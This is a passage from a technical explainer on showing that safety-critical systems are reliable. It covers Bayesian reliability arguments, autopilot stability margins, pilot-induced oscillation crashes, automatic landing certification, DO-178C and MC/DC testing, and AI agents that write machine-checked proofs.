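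Bayes' theorem can combine the two kinds of evidence, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no expert can justify such a complete set. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic prediction that any set of probabilities fitting those beliefs could give.

Suppose that a car maker's safety system has a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free, and that the whole fleet has run for a year without a failure of that system. A serious fault that caused frequent failures would have been exposed during the year, so the most pessimistic assumption is a fault of middling frequency, with about a 41 per cent chance of causing no failure across the fleet in a year. Even on that assumption, the year without a failure raises the chance that the system is fault-free from 50 to 71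 per cent, and the chance of a second such year is 83 per cent. If the initial chance of being fault-free were 90 per cent, the chance of a second year without a failure would be 97 per cent. For future periods much longer than the one observed, the guaranteed minimum chance of no failure falls back towards the initial chance that the system is fault-free.

Much therefore depends on that initial belief. A company can point to earlier products from the same process, but it can know only that nobody has found a fault in them, not that they were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggested treating such products as having a failure probability close to zero, which still yields a useful prediction. Data are also scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*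 (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to check the whole chain of reasoning, from following a standard, to confidence in fault-freeness, to a prediction of failure-free operation.

### Proven in use

Suppliers often want credit for the hours a product has already run elsewhere, and the standard IEC 61508 gives guidance on such claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its top level, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

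Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, described a typical case. A customer wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of 100 million hours without failure of the function in question. The formula requires only 46 million. They argued that the claim generally fails anyway, because the customer has not shown that the formula's conditions hold.

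The most demanding condition is that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insisted that the two distributions be "identical", and gave the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The logs from the 100 million hours of operation do not cover that mode, because nobody used it in normal service. If the new installation occasionally produces that combination, the software will stop performing its safety function.

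Someone must also have noticed and recorded every past failure, and the chance of failure must stay constant over time. The Boeing 787's generator software did not meet that last condition because of its 248-day counter. Influences that nobody has thought of can also affect software. In another of the paper's examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

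A reactor trip function can meet these conditions more easily than an operating system. If it returns to the same starting state after each demand, each demand is a separate trial. An operating system carries its state from start-up to shutdown, so the whole sequence of inputs in between is a single trial, and that sequence will probably never recur.

### Learned components and self-driving cars

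The formula is the same however the component was built. A neural network with frozen weights and a program written line by line both need 4.6 billion failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the same arithmetic determines how large a trial a weapon's target recogniser needs. How the component was built does affect how much confidence an assessor can have before the test. An assessor may reasonably believe that a short, thoroughly checked program is fault-free, but a network that interprets camera images will almost certainly make some mistakes.

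Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore suggested basing the initial confidence for a self-driving car on simpler safety subsystems that do not learn, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They extended conservative Bayesian inference to systems that are never perfect. The assessor states a belief θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile. After n miles without a fatality, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below some less ambitious limit p is

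θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per hundred million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe, the ordinary formula requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million, while one who is only 10 per cent sure of this needs 476 million. To support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile, the assessor who began 90 per cent sure needs about 190 million miles if there are no fatalities and 3.9 billion if there is one.

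Retraining the network, or moving the car to another city, makes past miles weaker evidence of future performance. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles carry over in full. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version must drive 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 per cent it must drive 170 million, far more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had a 90 per cent belief that the old version met the ambitious goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

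Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied the method to a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log may record a failure without recording its type. This missing detail matters only once a failure has occurred. After roughly 900 billion correct decisions and a single failure, restoring 95 per cent confidence takes about ten billion more correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of failure, and about ten trillion if it separates the types. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make one of the two errors, no amount of further driving can restore that confidence after a single error of that type. When the log is incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating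 the result for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest.

They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the last, which is doubtful for a car that spends an hour on a dry, empty road. Once they allowed for some doubt about it, confidence rose with the number of correct decisions and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Failures are also hard to count. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can see whether there would have been one without it, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the count is only as accurate as the simulation.

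## Showing that a feedback control loop is stable: autopilots and automatic landing

Engineers can assess the control law itself without running the system and counting failures. The aircraft's motion follows known equations, so they can calculate how it will respond under that law to disturbances no test pilot has met. They look mainly for instability, in which the aircraft's swings grow because corrections are too strong or too late.

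The equations of flight are nonlinear. Doubling the elevator angle does not exactly double the response, and the same angle has far more effect at high speed than at low speed. Engineers therefore pick one steady condition, such as level flight at 10,000 feet and 250 knots, and replace the equations with a linear approximation that is accurate for small movements around it. In a linear model the response is proportional to the command, and the equations are simple enough for engineers to determine exactly whether the loop is stable. They then repeat this analysis across the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loadings in which the aircraft may fly. Ten speeds, eight altitudes, three weights, three positions of the centre of gravity and four flap settings would give 2,880 models.

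### Gain and phase margins

A real aircraft can be unstable even when its model is stable, because the two differ slightly. Engineers therefore calculate how much difference the loop can tolerate. On paper, they cut the loop at one point and feed in a sine wave. The wave passes through the controller, the actuator and the aircraft, and returns to the cut delayed and changed in size. Because the controller subtracts what it measures, the returning wave normally opposes the original. A wave that returns half a cycle late has peaks where its troughs should be, so subtracting it reinforces the original. If that wave also returns at its original size, the oscillation sustains itself.

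The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. Engineers state it in decibels, and 6 decibels is about a factor of two. It protects against an aircraft that responds more strongly than the model predicts, perhaps because its control surfaces are more effective than wind tunnel tests indicated. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop could tolerate at the frequency where a signal returns from a trip around the loop at its original size. Engineers state it in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. It protects against lags that the model leaves out, such as a sensor filter or the computer's processing time.

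The customary minimum margins, 6 dB and 45 degrees, come from the American military specification MIL-F-9490D of 1975. They apply to the aircraft's ordinary motions at normal operating speeds. The specification required more, 8 dB and 60 degrees, at frequencies where the structure bends, and less at speeds beyond the normal range. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced it and directed designers of new aircraft to AS94900, SAE International's *Aerospace* standard for military flight controls, which has its own table of margins.

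Take an autopilot that holds the wings level, with the loop

K / (s(s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

K is the controller's gain. To find what happens to a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, engineers replace s with ω times the square root of −1. Each factor below the line then shrinks the wave and delays it:

| Factor | What it represents | Divides the size by | Delays the wave by |
|---|---|---|---|
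| s | Roll rate adding up to a bank angle | ω | 90° |
| s + 1 | The aircraft taking about a second to build up its roll rate | √(1 + ω²) | arctan ω |
| 0.1s + 1 | The actuator taking about a tenth of a second to move | √(1 + 0.01ω²) | arctan 0.1ω |

The total delay reaches half a cycle, 180 degrees, when the two arctangents add up to 90 degrees. That happens when ω × 0.1ω = 1, so ω = √10, or about 3.16. At this frequency the wave returns with size K / (√10 × √11 × √1.1) = K/11, so the gain margin is 11/K. With K = 2 it is 5.5, or 14.8 dB, far more than the specification requires.

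The phase margin is less comfortable. With K = 2, the wave returns at full size when ω is about 1.24, and the three delays there are 90, 51 and 7 degrees. That leaves 32 degrees before the total reaches 180, so the loop fails. With K = 1 the corresponding frequency drops to 0.78, the delays shrink, and the loop passes:

| Gain K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay that would destabilise it | Damping ratio | Result |
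|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 dB | 47° | 1.05 seconds | 0.45 | Passes |
| 2 | 14.8 dB | 32° | 0.45 seconds | 0.28 | Fails |

The largest gain that would pass is about 1.1. The damping ratio describes how quickly oscillations die away, and a loop with a ratio of 1 returns to its target without overshooting. The 2008 specification, *MIL-DTL-9490E*, requires a ratio of at least 0.3 for most autopilot modes. The K = 2 loop is below that, so it fails this test as well. After a sudden change of target, it would overshoot by about 40 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for K = 1.

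Accuracy requirements would not have revealed the problem. The same specification requires an autopilot to hold bank angle to within 1 degree in smooth air, and to reach that accuracy within 5 seconds of being switched on with a 5-degree error (3 seconds for fighters). In the linear model, both gains meet the 5-second limit.

Each margin covers only one error at a time. A loop with adequate margins of both kinds can still become unstable if the aircraft responds more strongly than expected and the actuator is also slow, so careful designers vary the two together. Many fighters are unstable without their controllers. For these aircraft, too little gain is as dangerous as too much, which is why the military figures apply in both directions.

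### Gain scheduling

No single gain suits the whole flight envelope. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft at twice the speed responds about four times as strongly to the same deflection. In the wings-level example, that would act like raising K from 1 to 4, if nothing else changed, and the phase margin would fall to about 18 degrees. Designers compensate with gain scheduling. They choose a suitable gain for each flight condition and store the gains in a table, and the computer interpolates between them as speed and altitude change.

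Gain scheduling leaves two gaps in the evidence. First, the engineers calculated the margins at fixed speeds, so the margins do not guarantee stability when the aircraft accelerates quickly from one condition to the next. Second, the controller depends on its airspeed reading. If a blocked probe showed half the true speed, the schedule would choose a gain four times too high, an error of 12 dB, which could destabilise a loop that only just met the 6 dB minimum. An assessor should therefore trace every measurement that feeds a gain schedule back to the fault tree.

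### Beyond the linear model

Engineers next simulate the full nonlinear equations, including the limits on how far and how fast each surface can move, the computer's sampling, gusts, and switching between modes. They fly large manoeuvres and rapid transitions in the simulator, which the linear models could not represent. They then run hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real flight computer, often connected to real actuators and hydraulics, receives artificial sensor signals and controls a simulated aircraft. These tests expose delays and sticking valves that were missing from the model. They also exercise the real code, although showing that the code meets its requirements is a separate task.

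In flight tests, pilots start in the middle of the flight envelope and work outwards. The aircraft's computer can add small oscillations to the control surfaces at a range of frequencies, and engineers compare the measured response with the model's prediction. If the two disagree, engineers correct the model before anyone flies faster. The flights therefore mainly validate the model, which engineers then use to assess stability in the thousands of conditions that nobody flew.

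Simulation covers only the cases someone runs, but a proof can cover every starting point in a region. For a nonlinear loop, the standard method of proof uses a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity V that behaves like energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. The system must therefore settle at the target, as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

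Suppose that an error x changes at rate v, and that the controller makes v change at the rate −x³ − v. Close to the target, x³ is so small that the linear model loses the restoring term altogether and cannot show whether the error dies away. Now take V = x⁴/4 + v²/2. Its rate of change is

x³v + v(−x³ − v) = −v²

This is never positive, so V cannot rise. V stops falling only while v is zero, and v cannot stay at zero unless x is also zero, because otherwise the restoring term sets the system moving again. The error therefore tends to zero from any starting point, and the proof does not require solving the equations of motion.

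Finding the Lyapunov function V is difficult because there is no general method for it. With a real actuator, V may decrease only within a certain distance of the target, because beyond that the control surface cannot move far enough. The proof then covers only that region. Certification of conventional autopilots seldom depends on such a proof, though researchers now look for Lyapunov functions for neural-network controllers as well.

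### Rate limits and pilot-induced oscillation

An actuator can move a control surface only so fast. Suppose the limit is 40 degrees per second and the stick commands a swing of 5 degrees either way at 6 radians per second, about one cycle a second. The surface needs to reach only 30 degrees per second, so it follows the command perfectly. If the swing grows to 20 degrees either way, the surface would need to reach 120 degrees per second. Instead, it moves at its limit the whole time, reaches only about 10 degrees either way, and lags the command by about 58 degrees of phase. That lag is more than the entire 45-degree phase margin. A linear analysis cannot reveal it, because a linear model gives the same lag for large and small commands.

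Pilots can produce this kind of command. A pilot who sees the nose rise pushes the stick forward. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot pushes harder, the nose drops too far, and the pilot pulls back harder still. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation, although the pilot is usually reacting reasonably to an aircraft that has just become slower to respond. Larger stick movements make the control surfaces lag more. In an aircraft that is unstable without its computer, the controller needs those surfaces at the same moment to keep the aircraft from diverging.

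Two of Sweden's Gripen fighters crashed this way. The first prototype began to oscillate in pitch while landing at Linköping in February 1989 and broke up on the runway. Saab, its manufacturer, revised the control laws. In August 1993 the same test pilot was flying a production aircraft in a display over Stockholm when his rapid stick movements drove the control surfaces to their rate limits. He lost control and ejected. The aircraft fell on an island close to crowds of spectators, but nobody was killed. Investigators found that Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency already knew that large, fast stick movements could cause divergent oscillations, but had not told the pilots because they considered this so unlikely.

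In April 1992 the YF-22, the prototype of the American F-22, made a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear, which changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. It began pitching up and down at about 40 feet, with its tail surfaces moving at their maximum rate, then hit the runway and slid for more than a kilometre. The pilot survived.

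Saab later added a filter that reduces the lag when an actuator reaches its rate limit. Wider margins would have been a poor remedy because the extra lag keeps growing as commands get larger. A better check is to put pilots in a simulator with accurate rate limits and give them tasks that require urgent, precise corrections, such as landing after a sudden sideways offset. An assessor should also ask for the largest command the actuators can follow at each frequency, and what happens when a command exceeds it. The belief that no pilot would move the stick that way needed testing with pilots, as did Boeing's assumption about how crews would react to MCAS.

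### Automatic landing: from the Trident to a probability limit

Landing demands the most of an autopilot because there is no time to correct even a small error near the ground. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit worked on the problem from the 1940s. By December 1962 its system had made over 10,000 safe landings, according to the aviation minister (Hansard, 1962), who was discussing a civil version for the Trident and VC10 airliners. The regulator, the Air Registration Board, wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. But 10,000 landings without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

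Approval came in stages. The board cleared the Trident's Autoflare on 3 June 1965, and a week later 80 passengers landed with it at Heathrow, as *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reported. Autoflare performed the flare, raising the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. It was a duplex system, meaning it had two channels. When the channels disagree, such a system can only disconnect, much as the revised MCAS does when its two sensors disagree, so the pilot must be able to take over. In the United States, the FAA had by then certified a system for the Boeing 707, described in *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965).

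In 1968, the British board still kept its blind-landing requirements in technical notes and working drafts, because it did not want to set arbitrary rules for something so new. According to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971), the Trident fleet had earned Category 2 clearance through a large number of landings in test aircraft. Under Category 2, the captain had to see the runway from a height of at least 100 feet. The airline was using flight recorders to gather evidence for Category 3, which allows landings in worse visibility.

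Recorders help because a landing that goes well still carries information. A tally of successes treats a perfect touchdown and a near miss alike. If engineers measure where each landing touches down, they can estimate the spread and calculate how often the aircraft would land outside the safe area. Modern rules state their requirements in that form. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) served as the American guidance until 20 May 2026, when the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* took over its requirements for equipment. The European equivalent is EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), which accepts these probabilities per landing:

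| Event | All conditions varying as expected | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

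The FAA uses the values in the middle column. The values in the right-hand column prevent a good average from hiding a weakness. An aircraft that lands badly only at its most rearward centre of gravity might meet the middle-column values, because few flights are loaded that way, but fail the right-hand ones. Both authorities also require automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. Applicants may not claim a lower risk because automatic landing is rarely used. If an airline uses it on one flight in a hundred, for example, the applicant may not divide the calculated risk by a hundred.

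### Monte Carlo simulation and flight trials

The permitted touchdown zone, from 60 to 823 metres, is 763 metres long. If touchdown points followed a bell curve centred on the middle of the zone, the standard deviation could be no more than about 80 metres. Each end of the zone would then be at least 4.75 standard deviations from the centre, which keeps the chance of landing beyond it to one in a million. A hundred test landings would not establish this, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be 16 per cent larger than the measured one, making a landing outside the zone about 20 times more likely. It is also not known whether touchdown points follow a bell curve that far from its centre.

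Engineers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated landing, the computer randomly picks a weight, a centre of gravity, a wind with its gusts, an error in the radio beam that marks the approach path, and small differences between sets of equipment. Values are picked as often as they would occur in service. The computer flies the approach faster than real time, records the touchdown and starts again. Three million landings with none outside a limit would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of landing outside a limit is no more than about 10⁻⁶. Applicants can run fewer if they fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, but they must then justify the shape of the curve.

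The result depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the model of the air close to the runway is wrong, all three million simulated landings will repeat the same mistake, and if the model draws gusts and crosswinds independently when they actually occur together, it will produce too few of the worst cases. The flight trials are mainly a check for such errors. EASA notes that programmes have typically used 100 landings, and the FAA has engineers compare the recorded path and touchdown point of real landings with the simulated ones. The FAA also uses about 100 approaches to show that at least 95 per cent of approaches that get below 500 feet end in a landing.

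The model is least likely to be wrong in ordinary weather, so both authorities want trials at the full steady wind assumed in the simulation, typically a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. Because such winds can be hard to find, they also accept at least four landings at 80 per cent of the limit, with further conditions. They are also cautious about high airports, where thin air makes aircraft land faster. Flights at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level, with a validated simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. For approval at 11,000 feet and above, simulation does not count and the aircraft has to land at that elevation.

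The model must also account for terrain. Many systems time the flare with a radio altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below. An aircraft approaching a runway on top of a sea wall crosses a 6-metre step 60 metres before the threshold, and the measured height suddenly drops. Applicants must examine this case, as well as runways at the top of a steep slope and runways that themselves slope.

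The analysis so far assumes that the equipment is working. For failures, the FAA distinguishes a fail-passive system, which disconnects without upsetting the aircraft's path, from a fail-operational system, which can complete the landing after any single failure. For a fail-operational system, the relevant period is the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, which takes an airliner about 16 seconds. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of failing in that time. The FAA allows a chance of at most 10⁻⁹ for a failure that could prevent a safe landing without warning, so one such channel is not enough. With a second independent channel, the chance that both fail is far below the limit. The calculation must also include any undetected fault already present when the aircraft reaches 200 feet.

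### Garmin Autoland

Automatic landing systems on airliners are designed for pilots to monitor, but Garmin Autoland, for small aircraft, takes over when the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces by radio what it is going to do, and lands. The FAA first certified it in May 2020 and had approved it for the Piper M600, the Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940 by the end of that year.

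AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that the system first activated in service on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the low pressure triggered the system automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed. Both pilots were conscious throughout. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator as saying that the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could not use the emergency functions separately. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

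Meanwhile, the system was sending air traffic control a message that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator said that everything worked as designed, so the false message is a matter for validation. The designers had treated a loss of pressure as a sign that nobody could fly the aircraft, but two people on this flight were able to fly it.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the equipment, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported only one real activation. One success in one attempt shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system works more than 5 per cent of the time. The case for it therefore depends on analysis, simulation and test landings, as the Trident's did. If the only pilot has collapsed, even a mediocre automatic landing is far better than none, so it is harder to show that the system will not take control from a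 healthy pilot and make a safe flight more dangerous. Pilots can switch it off, but this helps only if they realise in time that they should.

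## Showing that rule-based software does what its requirements say

A control law with good margins must still be programmed correctly, because a single sign error can make a stable loop unstable. Testing cannot show that the program meets the target for catastrophic failures, so authorities rely on development assurance. For civil aircraft software, this usually means following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe finished in 2011. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) describes how manufacturers may use it to gain approval, and EASA's guidance matches the FAA's as far as practicable.

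### From a requirement to tested code

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are statements that developers must show to be true of their software and its paperwork. The test-tool company Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at level A, the highest, and 26 at level D, the lowest level that has any. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the check.

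| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | 69 | 21 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The revised MCAS software on the 737 MAX must stay off when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This rule can illustrate how a requirement becomes tested code, though the more detailed requirements and tests described here are invented. Systems engineers write the rule before DO-178C applies. The software team restates it as a high-level requirement, which says what the program must do. They then write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. For example,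 the program might have to subtract one reading from the other 50 times a second and switch MCAS off once the difference has exceeded 5.5 degrees for three readings in a row. The programmer writes source code, a compiler translates it into object code, and testers run the object code on the flight computer. They try differences just below and just above 5.5 degrees, with each sensor reading higher in turn, and abnormal inputs such as a sensor that sends nothing.

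Developers also keep trace data that link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Following the links forwards shows whether any requirement was not implemented or tested, and following them backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for. In the example, the software team added "three readings in a row" to ignore brief electrical noise, so that condition does not come from the system requirement. Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement, and the team must send it to the safety engineers, who decide whether MCAS could do harm during the delay.

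Many of these checks now depend on tools. If a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output, developers must qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330. A code generator whose output nobody reviews could put a fault into the aircraft, so it must be developed almost as rigorously as the flight software. A tool that measures test coverage could only fail to reveal a fault, so it needs less rigor. Compilers usually don't need to be qualified because the tests run on the object code they produce.

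Any change after approval requires a change-impact analysis. Engineers use the trace data to find every requirement, module and test that depends on the altered item, then repeat the affected reviews and tests. They also look for effects that the trace data do not show, such as a longer running time that delays another task. If Boeing raised the 5.5-degree limit to 7, the programmer would change one number, but the safety engineers would have to reconsider how much one faulty sensor could affect MCAS. An unchanged program needs the same analysis when it moves to a different aircraft. The FAA lets developers reuse processes from the previous edition, DO-178B, if the processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher.

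*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) rewrites DO-178C as an explicit argument to see what its conclusion about safety rests on. It finds that the standard supports a claim about safety with evidence about correctness alone, which is valid only if a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. No objective directly requires developers to show that their software requirements are complete. The standard also rarely explains why its objectives are sufficient. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why. An assessor therefore can't settle a dispute about an alternative method by looking up the purpose of the original objective.

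### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests written from requirements may not exercise all of the code, because programmers make choices that no requirement mentions. Developers therefore measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, they measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, and a condition is one of the simple true-or-false items in it. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

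Take the rule "trip if A and (B or C)". In an invented reactor, A could mean that power is above 10 per cent, B that coolant flow is too low, and C that the water level in the pressurizer is too high. Three conditions have eight combinations of true (T) and false (F), but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
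| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. The pair TTF and TFF shows the same for B, and the pair TFF and TFT shows it for C.

Tests that meet only the weaker measures can miss obvious mistakes. The test TTF executes the trip instruction, which is enough for statement coverage. Adding FTF gives decision coverage, since the decision has now been both true and false, but a program that checked only A would pass both tests.

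MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives figures for about 20,000 logical expressions from five pieces of level A equipment. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many respondents called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

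Passing a set of tests with full MC/DC coverage is only limited evidence that the code is correct. The four tests check only four of the eight input combinations, so 16 different rules would pass them, and 15 of those are wrong. If the programmer wrote "B or C but not both", all four tests would pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but the reactor would not trip when flow is low and the water level is high at the same time. With only three inputs, it makes sense to run all eight tests. In NASA's software handbook, MC/DC is likewise a method for cases where running every combination is impractical.

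Coverage also says nothing about whether 10 per cent was the right power level, or whether the program responds quickly enough. And it cannot reveal missing code. If nobody wrote instructions for a blocked sensor, there is no line for the tests to miss. (For a neural network it says less still, because nearly every input runs the same arithmetic.)

Coverage is good at exposing gaps in the other evidence. When no test runs a line of code, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may be left over from an earlier version and have no purpose. They are not allowed to write a test for the line just by reading the code, because a tester who takes the expected answer from the code will expect whatever the code does, including its mistakes. An assessor should ask for the record of these gaps and how the developers resolved each one, because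 that record is more informative than a final coverage figure of 100 per cent.

Most developers measure coverage on the source code, although the aircraft runs the object code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that execute every statement of a logic-heavy source program might execute 75 per cent or less of the object code. At level A, developers must therefore also verify any object code they cannot trace to the source.

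### Proof in place of tests

The supplement DO-333 lets developers meet many of the objectives by formal proof instead of by review or testing. They must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and they must state their assumptions. They still have to run tests on the real computer, because a proof about a program does not cover the processor and its wiring.

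Model checking searches every state a model can reach. To check that an autopilot always has exactly one vertical mode active, the engineer writes the mode logic in a formal language, and the checker works through every sequence of button presses and events. If a sequence leaves two modes active, the checker prints it, and the engineer can replay it step by step. The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so a model with 30 of them has about a billion. Checkers use compact representations to handle much larger models, but engineers often still have to simplify the model and then justify the simplification.

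In abstract interpretation, an analyser works on the real code and tracks ranges of values instead of single values. If an altitude error lies between −500 and 500 feet and the gain is 0.02 degrees per foot, the command must lie between −10 and 10 degrees, so it will fit in a variable that can hold 100. This one calculation covers every possible flight. Sometimes the calculated ranges include values that cannot occur, and the analyser raises a false alarm that an engineer has to investigate.

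Airbus used an analyser of this type, Astrée, on the primary flight-control software of the A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. Bruno Blanchet, Patrick Cousot and colleagues, who built Astrée in Paris, reported in 2003 that the analyser they started from gave 1,200 false alarms on a program in this family. They extended it to handle constructions typical of such software, including digital filters, and reduced the number to 11. By the end of that year Astrée could analyse the A340 program in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer with no alarms, and Airbus went on to use it for the A380. The absence of alarms proved that the A340 program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads outside an array, but not that the aircraft pitches up when the pilot pulls the stick, since Astrée had no requirement of that sort to check.

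Engineers can verify such requirements by theorem proving, in which they state mathematically what the program must do and prove that the code does it, with a computer checking every step. The B method makes proof part of development. The engineer starts with an abstract model, such as one in which two trains may never occupy the same section of track, and adds detail in stages until the model is close enough to code to be translated automatically. Each stage generates statements called proof obligations, which are true only if the new version still conforms to the previous one.

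Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software for the driverless trains of Paris metro line 14 in this way. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that the models came to 115,000 lines of B, which translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. Software automatically proved about 92 per cent of the 27,800 proof obligations, leaving engineers more than 2,000 to prove interactively. After the proof was finished, neither testing nor the first months of passenger service, which began in October 1998, revealed a bug in the proved software. That is good evidence about the coding, though testing and a few months of service would also have missed a fault that appears once in a century. In the nuclear industry, engineers at Darlington in Canada wrote their shutdown requirements as formal tables for a similar purpose.

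### AI systems that write the proofs

Proving code correct takes so much work that it has rarely been done. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its developers had proved the code correct by 2009, but the proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or about half a day's work for each line of C.

AI systems have now greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. The engineer uses a proof assistant such as Coq, Isabelle or Lean, which has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows. An AI agent writes a proof, reads the error message if the kernel rejects it, and tries again. The agent's mistakes slow the work but do no harm, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs.

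Early on, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's Claude Code could finish many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had an agent work without a human expert. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a large Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent proved every lemma again without access to the internet or the old proofs. It proved 79 per cent of them at the first attempt, and the whole run took about 380 hours. Earlier automatic systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of lemmas in collections that were mostly easier.

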